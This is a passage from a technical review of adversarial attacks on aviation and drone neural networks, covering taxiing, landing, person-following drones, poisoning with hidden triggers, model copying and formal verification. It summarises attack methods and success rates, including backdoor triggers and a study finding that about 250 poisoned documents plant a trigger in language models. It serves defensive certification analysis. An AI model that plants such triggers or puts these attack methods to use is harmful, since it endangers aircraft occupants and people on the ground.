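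Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the attacker's intended error under stated assumptions about the attacker. The attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, in a white-box experiment but not in a black-box one. Some experiments let the attacker change any pixel of the digital image, while others allow only a printed pattern in front of the camera. When a test uses stored images, an error on one image doesn't affect the next. In a closed-loop test, the model's output steers the aircraft, so each error changes the images the camera captures next.

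### Taxiing

TaxiNet is a neural network that helps an aircraft follow the centreline while taxiing. It uses an image from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the line. A simple conventional controller turns the two estimates into a steering command. Boeing supplied an early version for *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) and required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. TaxiNet and similar networks have since become a common test case, usually with a simulated aircraft in X-Plane.

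In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) trained a small network for the same task. It received one image per second, shrunk to 128 greyscale pixels, from a simulated Cessna moving at 5 m/s. In 400 ordinary runs, the aircraft was on average 0.29 m from the centreline after 20 seconds, and never much more than 1 m from it.

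They then used a search program with full access to the network to alter every image, changing each pixel by up to a set limit on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). With a limit of 0.027, the program found no way to push the aircraft more than 10 m from the centreline. With 0.028, about 7 of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image, it succeeded after 26 seconds, and with 0.04 it succeeded after 11 seconds. Random changes did much less harm. With a limit of 0.035, the aircraft stayed within 5 m of the centreline even when the program tried 5,000 random alterations of each image and kept the worst.

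Success also depended on the aircraft's position. One successful sequence took it across the centreline in the gap between two painted dashes, where the network was easiest to mislead. When Julian and colleagues began the same sequence at other points, so that the aircraft crossed over a dash, it stayed within the 10 m limit. An attack success rate for this network would therefore depend on the starting points the experimenter chose.

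In *GUARDIAN*, Rober, Rose and How (2026) needed a smaller change. They attacked a taxiing network in X-Plane, with the change limited to 0.021, and show one run in which the aircraft leaves the runway, again defined as 10 m from the centreline. Their simulation updated the steering ten times a second and used a different controller. The smallest harmful change therefore depends on the whole set-up, so a maker that altered the controller would have to measure it again.

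Whether an attack counts as successful also depends on how far the aircraft must deviate. With a limit of 0.02, the aircraft in the 2020 experiment never went more than 5 m from the centreline. That is a failed attack if the threshold is 10 m, but it might count as a success under Boeing's requirement of 1.5 m.

Both experiments assume an attacker who can alter the image between the camera and the network. An attacker with that much access to the aircraft's computer might be able to change the steering command directly, which would be simpler. The results are more worrying if a change to the runway itself could have the same effect. Julian and colleagues worked out how the full-size image would have to look and found that the attack mainly darkened the lines at the edges. Dirt or paint could do something similar, but the researchers did not test this.

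TaxiNet also fails without an attacker. In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022), ordinary runway markings led the simulated aircraft off the runway. *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (2023) describes a view near the runway's edge that could lead to a failure by day but not at night, because the runway lights helped the network. *SAVER* (2024) added random noise to every pixel and started the aircraft 5 m off the centreline. After 100 m of taxiing, the aircraft could not be relied on to be within 1 m of the line even 90% of the time. Experimenters need such baselines to tell how much of an error an attack caused, but attackers can also use them to find places and conditions in which the network already performs poorly.

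### Vision-based landing

In a typical camera-based landing system, a neural network finds the four corners of the runway in the image, and a geometric calculation converts them into the aircraft's position. A small error in locating a corner can cause a large error in the calculated position.

Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, tested a system of this kind at Airbus. On 1,000 undisturbed images, the median position error was about 200 m. For each of 100 stored images, they then searched for the most harmful combination of camera roll (up to 10° either way) and contrast (0.7 to 1.4 times normal). After two seconds of searching per image, the median error exceeded 1,000 m. The system was most sensitive close to the runway. Within 2.6 km, a roll of about 15° was enough to make it fail on more than 90% of images, while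 farther out it took about 30°.

These disturbances imitate turbulence and changing light rather than an attacker, but the experiment also shows that an attack test can miss large errors if it relies on one method. A standard white-box method, which follows the model's gradient towards larger errors, got stuck at a median error of about 500 m and did worse than trying values at random. A maker that used only this method would have reported a system about twice as good as it was.

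The errors are also hard to translate into failure conditions. Theau and Ducoffe counted a runway that the network missed as an error of 5,000 m, so the median may combine wrong positions with missing ones. The safety assessment treats these as different failures, because a crew usually notices a missing position but may trust a wrong one. Their 1,000 m limit for a safe error is also far too loose for the last part of a landing. In the simulated attacks on the instrument landing system, a sideways shift of 18 m put the aircraft close to the edge of the runway.

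*Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection* (Li, Angelov and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of deliberate attacks on a runway-detection model trained to resist altered images. The tests measured the model's average error in six quantities, including the distance and angle to the runway. Seven kinds of attack raised the error from 19.5% to 21.4% on 2,221 synthetic images and from 26.3% to 29.0% on 103 real ones. These increases are small, but the same attack methods had produced the altered images used in training, so the test shows little about attacks that the developers had not anticipated. The error is also a percentage averaged over distances and angles, so it cannot be converted into metres.

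None of these tests lets the error affect the rest of the approach. The set-up in *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System* (Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues, 2023) would allow this. A camera-based system lands a simulated Beechcraft Baron while a program searches for landings that break the specifications. The search was for ordinary failures, but an attack experiment could use the same set-up. The results would still be difficult to compare with those for another landing system. According to *LARD 2.0* (2026), work on vision-based landing typically relies on proprietary data or a single simulator and rarely describes the operational design domain in detail.

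### Drones that follow a person

The experiments with the most realistic attackers concern small drones that follow a person. Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues (2023), in *Flying Adversarial Patches*, attacked PULP-Frontnet, a network that estimates a person's position from a drone's camera image so that the drone can keep the person in view. In their scenario, a second drone carries a printed pattern that makes the network output a position the attacker chose. They tested this with full knowledge of the network, inserting the pattern digitally into stored images, and concluded that an attacker could gain full control over the drone's movements.

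*Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up with real flights, reported a more modest result. The attacking drone tried to lead the victim drone along a curve about a metre wide. Without an attack, the victim was on average 0.57 m from that curve because it was following a person elsewhere. With the attacking drone and no person present, the distance fell to 0.47 m. With both present it was 0.34 m, but the person's path explains part of that improvement, and in the second half of the flight the person drew the victim away from the attacker. The printed pattern also caused so much drag that the attacking drone had to fly slowly. The attack clearly distracted the victim, but the flights don't demonstrate full control.

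*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) reports a more successful attack, which uses a patterned umbrella against drones that follow a person. Many such drones hold their distance by keeping the person the same size in the image. A pattern on the umbrella makes the tracking network lock onto a small part of it, so the drone reacts as if the person had moved away and flies closer. In white-box tests on recorded video, the attack succeeded on an average of 53.6% of frames across four networks and a range of success thresholds.

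In the closed-loop tests, the same approach brought the drone within 9 m, the range of a net gun, in every trial. For safety, an operator carried the drone by hand and moved it according to the tracking output. The trials started between 6 and 12 m away, so in some the drone was already within range before the attack began. The attack met a stricter criterion, bringing the drone within half a metre, in every trial on the two networks that Xie and colleagues attacked with a pattern designed to keep working at close range, but in none with the simpler patterns.

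They also flew three commercial drones ten times each, without knowing what networks the drones contained. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started 12 m away and came within 9 m in six flights and within 6 m in three, but never crashed. The smaller DJI Neo crashed in six flights and the HoverAir X1 in eight. Only one of the umbrellas worked on these drones. Ten flights give only a rough estimate of the success rate. Six successes are compatible with a true rate between about 26% and 88%, and zero crashes with a true crash rate of up to about 26%.

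### Collision avoidance and the detection of other traffic

There is much less evidence, measured in metres or feet, of how attacks affect collision avoidance. Collision-avoidance networks often take a few numbers, such as the other aircraft's distance and speed, instead of an image. An attacker therefore has to falsify those measurements, for example with radio signals like those that created false aircraft on TCAS. Researchers have used mathematical proofs to study several of these networks.

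The closest attack experiment, in *Explainable and Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Mobility* (2022), made small changes to the inputs of programs that had learned to keep aircraft apart in simulated air traffic control. In some tests, attacking only at moments that the program's own outputs identified as important did more damage than attacking at random moments, while in others the choice of moments made no difference. A monitor designed to detect long-lasting disturbances could miss an attack that needs only a few moments.

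A detect-and-avoid system finds other aircraft itself, sometimes with a camera, and steers away from them. In principle, somebody could paint a pattern on an aircraft to hide it from the camera. *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (2022) mentions patterns that hid aircraft from a detector in images taken from above, but at that time nobody had tested them outside a computer. Distance makes such an attack difficult. If the camera's image is 4,000 pixels wide and covers 60°, an aircraft with a 10 m wingspan is about 17 pixels across at 2 km. A pattern 1 m wide would cover fewer than 2 pixels, so any fine detail would disappear.

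### From single images to flight

The experiments differ so much that their results cannot be ranked by success rate.

| Function | Attacker's knowledge and means | Test | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing (Julian and colleagues) | Full knowledge; changes of up to 0.028 in every pixel | Closed-loop simulation | More than 10 m from the centreline |
| Taxiing (Rober and colleagues) | Full knowledge; changes of up to 0.021 in every pixel | Closed-loop simulation, one run shown | More than 10 m from the centreline |
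| Landing (Theau and Ducoffe) | No attacker; worst roll and contrast within limits | 100 stored images | Median position error above 1,000 m |
| Runway detection (Li and colleagues) | Seven methods of altering images | 2,324 stored images | Average error 2 to 3 percentage points higher |
| Following a person (Hanfeld and colleagues) | Full knowledge; printed pattern on a second drone | Real flight | 0.47 m from the attacker's path, compared with 0.57 m |
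| Following a person (Xie and colleagues) | Full knowledge; printed umbrella | Closed loop, drone carried by hand | Within 0.5 m for two networks |
| Following a person (Xie and colleagues) | No knowledge of the drone's network; printed umbrella | 10 real flights per drone | Crashes in 0, 6 and 8 flights |

Printing a pattern and photographing it from a distance can destroy its effect. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), the printed patterns "completely failed" to cause errors. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, had better results against a network that finds cars in aerial images. Finding cars is not a flight function, but the experiment compares digital and printed patterns directly. On stored images, strips around the car worked best, reducing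 the network's confidence that it saw a car by up to 86%. Outdoors, a pattern of about 1.2 by 0.8 m on the roof worked best, reducing confidence by 66% to 80%. A manufacturer that printed only the pattern that worked best digitally would have underestimated the threat.

Changes of scene and lighting also affect the attacks. The umbrella patterns still worked when either the person or the place was new, but their success rate on frames fell to 34% when both were new. Woo and Lee simulated bad weather while designing their patterns to prepare them for it, but found that this did not necessarily help.

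Motion and filtering over time weaken an attack that works only on some images. If a landing system averages its last ten position estimates, one image with a 100 m error shifts the result by 10 m, and ten such images in a row shift it by the full 100 m. If an attack works on 80% of images and has to work on 20 in succession, its chance of success is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%, provided the images are independent. But consecutive images of the same scene are very similar, so a pattern that causes an error once may well cause another a tenth of a second later. Single-image tests cannot show whether it does, and Theau and Ducoffe leave consecutive images to future work.

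The control loop can weaken or amplify an attack. In the taxiing experiments, the controller steered back towards the centreline whenever the attack was too weak, so the attacker had to sustain the attack for 11 seconds or more. In the umbrella attack, each error brought the drone closer, which gave its camera a sharper view of the pattern and made the next error larger. As a result, an attack that worked on about half of all frames could bring the drone into contact every time.

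Other protections around the model also stop weak attacks more readily than strong ones. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023) tested this on simulated cars. The best attack always succeeded without a driver or safety features to intervene, and still succeeded in 82.6% of cases with them. The same protections stopped every simpler attack. A maker that tests its safeguards only against simple attacks could therefore wrongly conclude that they stop all attacks.

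The share of an attack's effect on images that carries over to flight varies. It may be close to zero if the camera can't resolve the pattern, while an attack that reinforces itself can do more in flight than its success on individual frames suggests. A manufacturer that has only image results should follow them with a closed-loop test using its own camera, controller and approach path.

### Attacks during development

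A poisoning attack happens before the aircraft flies. The attacker may try to make the model worse overall, but a hidden trigger is more dangerous. A model with a hidden trigger behaves normally until a particular mark or combination of inputs appears, then produces the output the attacker chose. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the trigger, because correct answers on test images that don't contain it are no evidence against it, however many there are.

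There is little evidence from aviation on data poisoning. Li and colleagues name poisoned data as a threat to runway detection, but their experiments alter images and don't include a hidden trigger. The evidence on how much poisoned data an attacker needs comes from other kinds of model.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) trained language models of very different sizes and found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a trigger in all of them, although the largest models learned from more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. This result should not be assumed to hold for runway models without testing, but if it did, adding more clean images would not make the attacker's task harder.

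Clean data might even help the attacker. If an attacker adds wrongly labelled images that all show a certain mark beside the runway, correctly labelled images without the mark might teach the model that the mark determines the label.

A reviewer who spot-checks a random 1% of the images has a 92% chance of seeing at least one of 250 poisoned ones, but may not recognise it as poisoned if a runway corner is only a few pixels out of place.

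Pretrained models carry the same danger. Developers often adapt a model that somebody else trained on a large collection of images to their own task. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted a trigger in a network that recognised American road signs. The trigger still worked after they retrained the network for Swedish signs, and accuracy fell by 25% on average when the trigger was present.

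Li and colleagues' runway model shows how a trigger hidden in an existing network could reach an aviation system. They started with a large image network, trained it on pictures of road lanes and then adapted it to runways by adjusting only 7.4 million additional or final-layer parameters, leaving the original weights unchanged. This saves a great deal of computing. There is no sign that anyone had tampered with the network, but if someone had, the part containing the trigger would have gone into the runway model unaltered. Checking only the runway images would leave the original network and the road-lane training unexamined.

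### What a copied model is worth to an attacker

Most of the successful attacks above assume full knowledge of the model. In an oracle attack, an attacker can approximate that knowledge by training a copy on the model's outputs. Papernot and colleagues demonstrated this on an online image-recognition service in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017). They used the copy to alter images of handwritten digits, and the service misclassified 84% of them. Recognizing digits is a far simpler task than finding a runway, so the figure may be much lower for a landing system.

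The umbrella experiments give a rough idea of how much an attacker gains by knowing the model. Patterns that worked at close range succeeded on 53.6% of frames against the network they were designed for and on 4.0% against other networks. For simpler patterns that resembled a standing person, the rates were 33.9% and 13.1%. An attacker with an exact copy of the target network would get the higher rate in each pair. An imperfect copy would probably give a rate in between, but Xie and colleagues did not make one.

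Small differences between a copy and the original can also weaken an attack. The version of PULP-Frontnet that runs on the drone uses rounded numbers to save memory. Hanfeld and colleagues designed patterns for the full-precision network and tested them on the rounded one. With their best method for this test, the patterns were only slightly less effective than patterns designed for the rounded network. With an older method, the error in placing the false person was about two and a half times as large. A maker therefore cannot count on small differences between versions to stop an attack.

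A maker also should not rely on secrecy, even though patterns transfer poorly between networks. The umbrella that worked on the commercial drones had a transfer rate of only 18.2% on frames, yet it caused two of the three models to crash in most flights. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017) reported a similar result with road signs. Subtle changes made for one network did not fool a second, but obvious ones often did. An attacker without a copy of the network may therefore need a more conspicuous pattern, which people are more likely to notice.

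How easily an attacker can copy the model depends on the product. Anyone can buy a consumer drone and study it for months, and Xie and colleagues consider it realistic to extract the neural network by reverse engineering. For an airliner, the attacker might need a discarded aircraft computer or access to the maker's computer network. Limiting the number of queries helps only if the attacker has to go through an interface that the maker controls, because someone who owns the hardware can query it without limit.

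### Why a 40% success rate is not a 40% risk

Imagine an experiment in which a pattern beside the runway misleads a landing system in 40 of 100 simulated approaches. The experimenter had an exact copy of the model and could put the pattern anywhere. The result is the chance of success for an attacker who already has both. The chance that an attempt on a real aircraft causes a failure condition has more parts:

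chance of harm per attempt = chance of gaining the access × chance of misleading the model with that access × chance that nothing stops the error from causing harm

If one attacker in 20 obtained the copy and reached the site, and a second instrument or the crew caught nine errors in ten, the probability that an attempt would cause an uncaught error would be 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.002, or one in 500. Calculating the risk per flight would also require the number of attempts per flight, which nobody knows. An assessor who entered 40% in a fault tree as a failure probability would be assuming that someone with a perfect copy attacks every approach.

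An attacker's chance of success can also be higher than 40%. If the pattern stays in place while five aircraft land, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of misleading at least one is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. If the 40 successes all occurred in low sun, an attacker can wait for a clear evening and may succeed almost every time. An attacker could also choose a foggy day, when the crew is unlikely to notice the error, so the factors in the formula are not independent.

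The figure still helps security engineers judge the level of threat, because it shows that the attack is feasible for someone with the stated access. They can then examine how hard that access is to obtain. They also need the individual results behind the percentage. If 38 of the 40 errors moved the touchdown point by less than a metre and two moved it off the runway, those two matter most, and the engineers should find out what the two approaches had in common.

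## Mathematical proofs that a model resists attack

An attack experiment can miss errors, as a standard attack on Airbus's camera-based landing system did when it stalled at about half the error that a better search found. A proof can rule out errors for every input in a stated set, including inputs that nobody has tried. The set usually consists of small changes to one known input. A model *f* is locally robust at an input *x* if its output stays within a stated tolerance for every input *x*′ within a distance ε of *x*:

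if distance(*x*′, *x*) ≤ ε, then |*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*)| ≤ tolerance

If the model sorts inputs into classes, the usual requirement is that the class stays the same. Researchers often define the distance as the largest change in any single input value. With ε = 0.05, every pixel of an image may change by up to 0.05 on the 0-to-1 brightness scale.

### How a verifier works

A verifier is a program that takes a network, a set of inputs and a requirement, and searches for a proof or a counterexample. Consider an invented taxiing network that estimates the distance from the centreline, in metres, from two brightness values, *a* and *b*. It has three neurons:

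*h*₁ = max(0, *a* + *b*)

*h*₂ = max(0, *a* − *b*)

output = *h*₁ − *h*₂

The operation max(0, ·), called a ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and is very common in neural networks. For *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.5, the output is 1.1 − 0.1 = 1.0 m. Suppose the maker requires the output to stay between 0.75 and 1.25 m.

The simplest method, interval bounds, replaces each number with the range of values it can take. With ε = 0.05, *a* lies between 0.55 and 0.65 and *b* between 0.45 and 0.55. So *h*₁ lies between 1.0 and 1.2, and *h*₂ between 0 and 0.2. The output is at least 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8 and at most 1.2 − 0 = 1.2. This proves, with only a few additions, that the requirement holds for every pair of brightness values in the ranges for *a* and *b*.

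With ε = 0.1, the same calculation gives an output between 0.6 and 1.3 m, which extends beyond the limits. The lower figure combines the smallest *h*₁ with the largest *h*₂, but no single pair of inputs produces both, so the result is not a counterexample. The verifier can show that the requirement holds by splitting the problem into two cases. If *a* is at least as large as *b*, the output simplifies to 2*b*, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2. If *a* is smaller than *b*, then *h*₂ is zero and both inputs lie between 0.5 and 0.6, so the output lies between 1.0 and 1.2.

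With ε = 0.15, the requirement fails. The inputs *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.35 give 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70 m, which is a genuine counterexample.

Each ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 ReLUs could have 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Practical verifiers tighten the bounds first and split into cases only where they must, but they still run out of time on many problems. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026), a study of networks that locate key points in images, warns that a proof may fail because the bounds are loose rather than because the model is weak. Random trials can show how much loose bounds matter, and in that study 100 random changes per image gave an upper limit on the share of images for which a proof was possible.

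### The ACAS Xu networks

The best-known test case comes from aviation. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified a prototype of ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 GB, a burden for certified aircraft computers. The 45 neural networks that could replace the table take up less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five options: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn left or right.

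Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot rule out errors between the tested points. Because the networks have only five inputs, Katz and colleagues could prove requirements over whole regions of possible encounters. For 42 of the networks, they proved in about 11 hours of computing that the advice is never "clear of conflict" in two kinds of encounter with an aircraft directly ahead. Proving a requirement about distant, slower aircraft took about 110 hours for 41 networks, and the verifier timed out on the other four. Another search found an encounter in which a network's advice was inconsistent with the original table. Simulations had already suggested this discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network.

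They also tested local robustness on one network at five arbitrarily chosen encounters. The network was robust at all five for changes of up to 0.025 in its input units, but at only three for changes of up to 0.1. Computing time rose steeply with the size of the change. For one encounter, the proof took 6 seconds at 0.01 and 4 hours at 0.1.

### Networks that look at runways

Image networks are harder to verify because every pixel is an input. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh et al., 2024) studies an Airbus prototype that recognises aircraft, vehicles and people on the ground. The network has about 8,000 ReLUs and takes greyscale images of only 32 by 32 pixels. The verification covered the 1,145 of 1,342 test images that the network classified correctly. Airbus does not intend to use this version in a product.

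| Permitted change | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided | Average time per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of up to 0.05 in each pixel | 21% | 30% | 49% | 315 s |
| Noise of up to 0.1 in each pixel | 1% | 76% | 23% | 1,887 s |
| Brightness shift of up to 0.1 | 98% | 2% | 0% | 80 s |
| Brightness shift of up to 0.5 | 87% | 13% | 0% | 84 s |
| Contrast change of up to 50% | 73% | 27% | 0% | 29 s |

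The percentages for noise and brightness are based on the 1,097 images that the verifier finished within 80 hours each. Brightness is easier to verify because one number describes the change to the whole image, while noise can change 1,024 pixels independently. The table makes the classifier look slightly better than it is, because it leaves out the images that the classifier got wrong without any disturbance. Of all 1,342 test images, only 235, or 18%, were both correctly classified and proved robust to noise of 0.05.

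Camera movement can change pixels by almost their full range. If the camera turns by 1°, for example, a white runway marking may move onto pixels that were black. A noise proof with ε large enough to cover this would also have to cover countless images that no camera could produce, and it would almost certainly fail. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, instead calculate the range of values that each pixel can take as the camera moves, assuming the scene is flat. They applied this to a network that tells the pilot whether the runway is visible, and certified 16% of test images for camera shifts of 10 cm and 1% for rotations of 1°. For comparison, an aircraft approaching at 70 m/s moves 7 m between images if its camera takes ten per second. The developers had not trained this network for robustness, so other networks may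 do better.

If a network draws a box around the runway, its maker should derive the tolerance for error in the box from the landing requirement, because a box that scores well on the usual measure of accuracy can still give the wrong distance. That measure is the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the area they cover together, and *Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) extended interval bounds to it. Suppose that the true box is 100 by 40 pixels and that a verifier proves each edge stays within 2 pixels of its true position. The worst case is a box of 96 by 36 pixels, which scores 3,456/4,000, or 0.86. With that box, a system that judged distance from the runway's apparent width would overestimate a distance of 2 km by about 80 m.

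All these proofs concern single images. Verifying a whole landing also requires a mathematical description of what the camera sees from each position. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) expressed the geometry of a simple camera as additional network layers and joined them to the landing controller. The combined network takes the aircraft's position as input, and ordinary verifiers could check it.

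### Verification tools in 2025 and 2026

The organisers of an annual competition run verifiers from different teams on the same problems. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the original ACAS Xu proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 contest allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 ACAS Xu problems. One group of researchers now makes harder versions of these and other old problems, because many are too easy to reveal differences between modern tools.

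The networks have also grown. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists about 13,000 parameters for an ACAS Xu network, 203,000 for a taxiing controller and up to 262,000 for Collins Aerospace networks that predict when a part will wear out. Another Collins Aerospace network has 1.8 million parameters and 1.2 million inputs, but fewer than half of the teams voted to include it in the main contest. The 2026 problems include a version of the widely used YOLO object detector, cut down to a much smaller network and images of 52 by 52 pixels.

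Even when a model is trained to make proofs easier, many of its correct answers cannot be proved robust. One such model in the 2026 contest sorts small colour photographs into ten classes with 83.5% accuracy. When each colour value may change by 2 of 255 levels, the leading verifier proved only 66.0% of test images both correct and robust, and left 6.6% undecided after 1,000 seconds each. A similar model built to withstand changes of 8 levels was 57.2% accurate, and the verifier proved 35.5% of images. Proofs are practical for networks with a handful of inputs, but for camera images they remain limited to small pictures and small changes.

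### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can handle much larger networks, at the cost of a small chance that the guarantee is wrong. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy and takes the most frequent answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the leading answer has probability *p*A and the runner-up has probability *p*B, then the majority answer cannot change within the radius

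*R* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, *p*A = 0.9 and *p*B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. An attacker who moves the image by that distance shifts its noisy copies by 1.28 standard deviations of the noise. In the worst case, this ties the top two answers by lowering the leading answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.5 and raising the runner-up's from 0.1 to 0.5.

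Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all colour values. Switching one colour value of one pixel from 0 to 1 gives a distance of 1, which exceeds the radius. A change spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, stays within the radius only if each value changes by no more than 0.0017, less than half of one brightness level. A printed pattern that covers 20 by 20 pixels and changes each of its 1,200 values by 0.5 has a distance of about 17, or 27 times the radius.

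A more confident network gives a larger radius, but it is still far too small. If the network gave the same answer for all of 10,000 noisy copies, the maker could conclude with 99.9% confidence that *p*A is at least 0.9993, which gives a radius of 1.6. Stronger noise also enlarges the radius but hides detail in the image. The guarantee applies only to the majority vote, so the aircraft has to carry out the vote in flight. With 1,000 copies per image and ten images per second, the network would have to run 10,000 times a second.

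### Proved changes and real attacks

A proof covers only the input changes it names, and few real attacks stay within them.

| Threat | Change in the model's input | Does a noise proof cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Camera noise | Small changes in all pixels | Yes, up to ε |
| Printed pattern beside the runway | Large changes in a few pixels | No |
| False radio signal | A plausible but false distance or position | Only if the error is smaller than ε |
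| Hidden trigger from poisoned training data | A particular mark appears | Only if the mark changes every pixel by less than ε |
| Access to the aircraft's computer | Any change at all | No, because nothing keeps the attacker within ε |

A maker could attempt a separate proof for printed patterns. On a 32 by 32 pixel image, a 5 by 5 pixel pattern fits in 784 positions. If the proof for each position took 315 seconds, the average for noise of 0.05 in the Airbus study, one image would take almost three days. These proofs would still not cover a larger pattern or two patterns at once.

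A proof can be correct and still leave a system open to attack by false radio signals. Katz and colleagues proved that an ACAS Xu network advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. An attacker who can simulate such an aircraft can therefore make the network advise that turn.

### Gaps between the proof and the aircraft

Proofs of local robustness cover only the inputs near sampled ones, but approval covers the whole operational design domain. For a model with five inputs, a maker could cover the whole domain by dividing each input's range into 20 parts and verifying all 3.2 million resulting boxes, which would take 37 days on one computer at one second per box. An image of 1,024 pixels would produce far too many boxes to verify this way. The maker could still use a test set to estimate what share of ordinary images a proof would cover, but an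 attacker can look for images that the proof doesn't cover.

Some researchers reduce the number of inputs by replacing the camera with a second network that generates runway images. The taxiing controller in the competition has four inputs: the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent variations in the surroundings. A verifier can check every combination of these within a chosen range. The result holds only for images that the generator can produce, and a generator trained on normal taxiways is unlikely to produce one with a misleading pattern on the ground.

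A proof may also fail to hold on the aircraft because many proofs treat numbers as exact, while the aircraft's processor rounds them, and two processors may round differently. If two classes have scores of 0.5003 and 0.5001, a rounding error of 0.0005 can reverse the decision. If the maker knows that rounding changes each score by at most 0.001, it can require the verifier to prove a lead of more than 0.002. If the aircraft uses a compressed version of the network, the maker has to verify that version. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper with contributors from Airbus, Thales and other manufacturers, acknowledged concerns about floating-point arithmetic but left them outside its scope, along with cybersecurity.

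Verifiers also round numbers, and they contain programming errors. Katz and colleagues checked the accumulated rounding error regularly but could not guarantee that their results were sound. In the main part of the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a required counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, did so once in more than 3,000 problems, and the fourth-placed tool did so 94 times. The organisers normally discover a false proof only when another tool finds a valid counterexample, so an error that all tools share may go unnoticed. Some problems have answers known in advance to catch such errors. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, had no recorded errors, although its makers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI model wrote the code from a person's instructions.

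A better remedy is for the verifier to produce a proof that a small, separate program can check. An aviation authority would then need to trust only the checker. Ladner and colleagues say that a longer-term goal of the competition is to make such proofs compulsory.

Finally, the requirement may be wrong. Katz and colleagues expected "clear of conflict" never to score worst when the other aircraft is distant and slow. They found counterexamples in 35 networks, but the behaviour was acceptable because the networks are designed to favour their previous advice. That mistake only wasted time, but a requirement that is too weak is more dangerous because the proof succeeds and nobody investigates further.

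Local robustness is a weak requirement because it only requires a network's answer to stay the same when the input changes slightly. A network that mistakes a person for an empty taxiway can meet this requirement by repeating the mistake. Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, conclude that robustness only partly demonstrates that a function does what its makers intend. They also doubt that any text or model could describe every way a runway may look, and this difficulty is why developers use images instead of written requirements.

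### Whether proofs should count as evidence

In *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) found verifiers too slow and too limited for real aerospace models. They also objected that most proofs concern pixel noise rather than changes such as brightness or scale. They preferred to estimate the probability of failure from simulated landings across the operational design domain. Verifiers have since improved, and Durand went on to develop the camera-movement proofs. Those proofs certified only a low share of cases, which supports the paper's doubts about using verifiers on real models. Estimating the probability of failure has a weakness against attackers, who do not choose conditions at random.

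Proofs are useful even without an attacker, because noise, changing light and small camera movements occur on every flight, and a proof covers all combinations of them within its limits. Elboher and colleagues report that EASA sees verification as a likely means of compliance, although it considers present techniques limited in scale and in what they can express. If a proof fails, any counterexample found is still useful, as the discrepancy in ACAS Xu was. A new attack method can make an attack test outdated, but it cannot invalidate a correct proof about an unchanged model.

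On this evidence, a maker can reasonably claim credit for proofs in the safety assessment, provided their limits match the disturbances expected in service. In the security assessment, the maker should get credit for a proof only if something keeps the attacker within those limits. Another check on the aircraft can sometimes do this. Suppose a collision-avoidance system compares the distance measured by radio with a camera's estimate and rejects any difference above 100 m. If the camera's estimate may be wrong by up to 50 m, an attacker can falsify the radio distance by up to 150 m without triggering the check. A proof that the advice remains safe for errors of up to 150 m would then cover every false distance that passes the check, as long as the attacker cannot also deceive the camera.

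## Tests of defences

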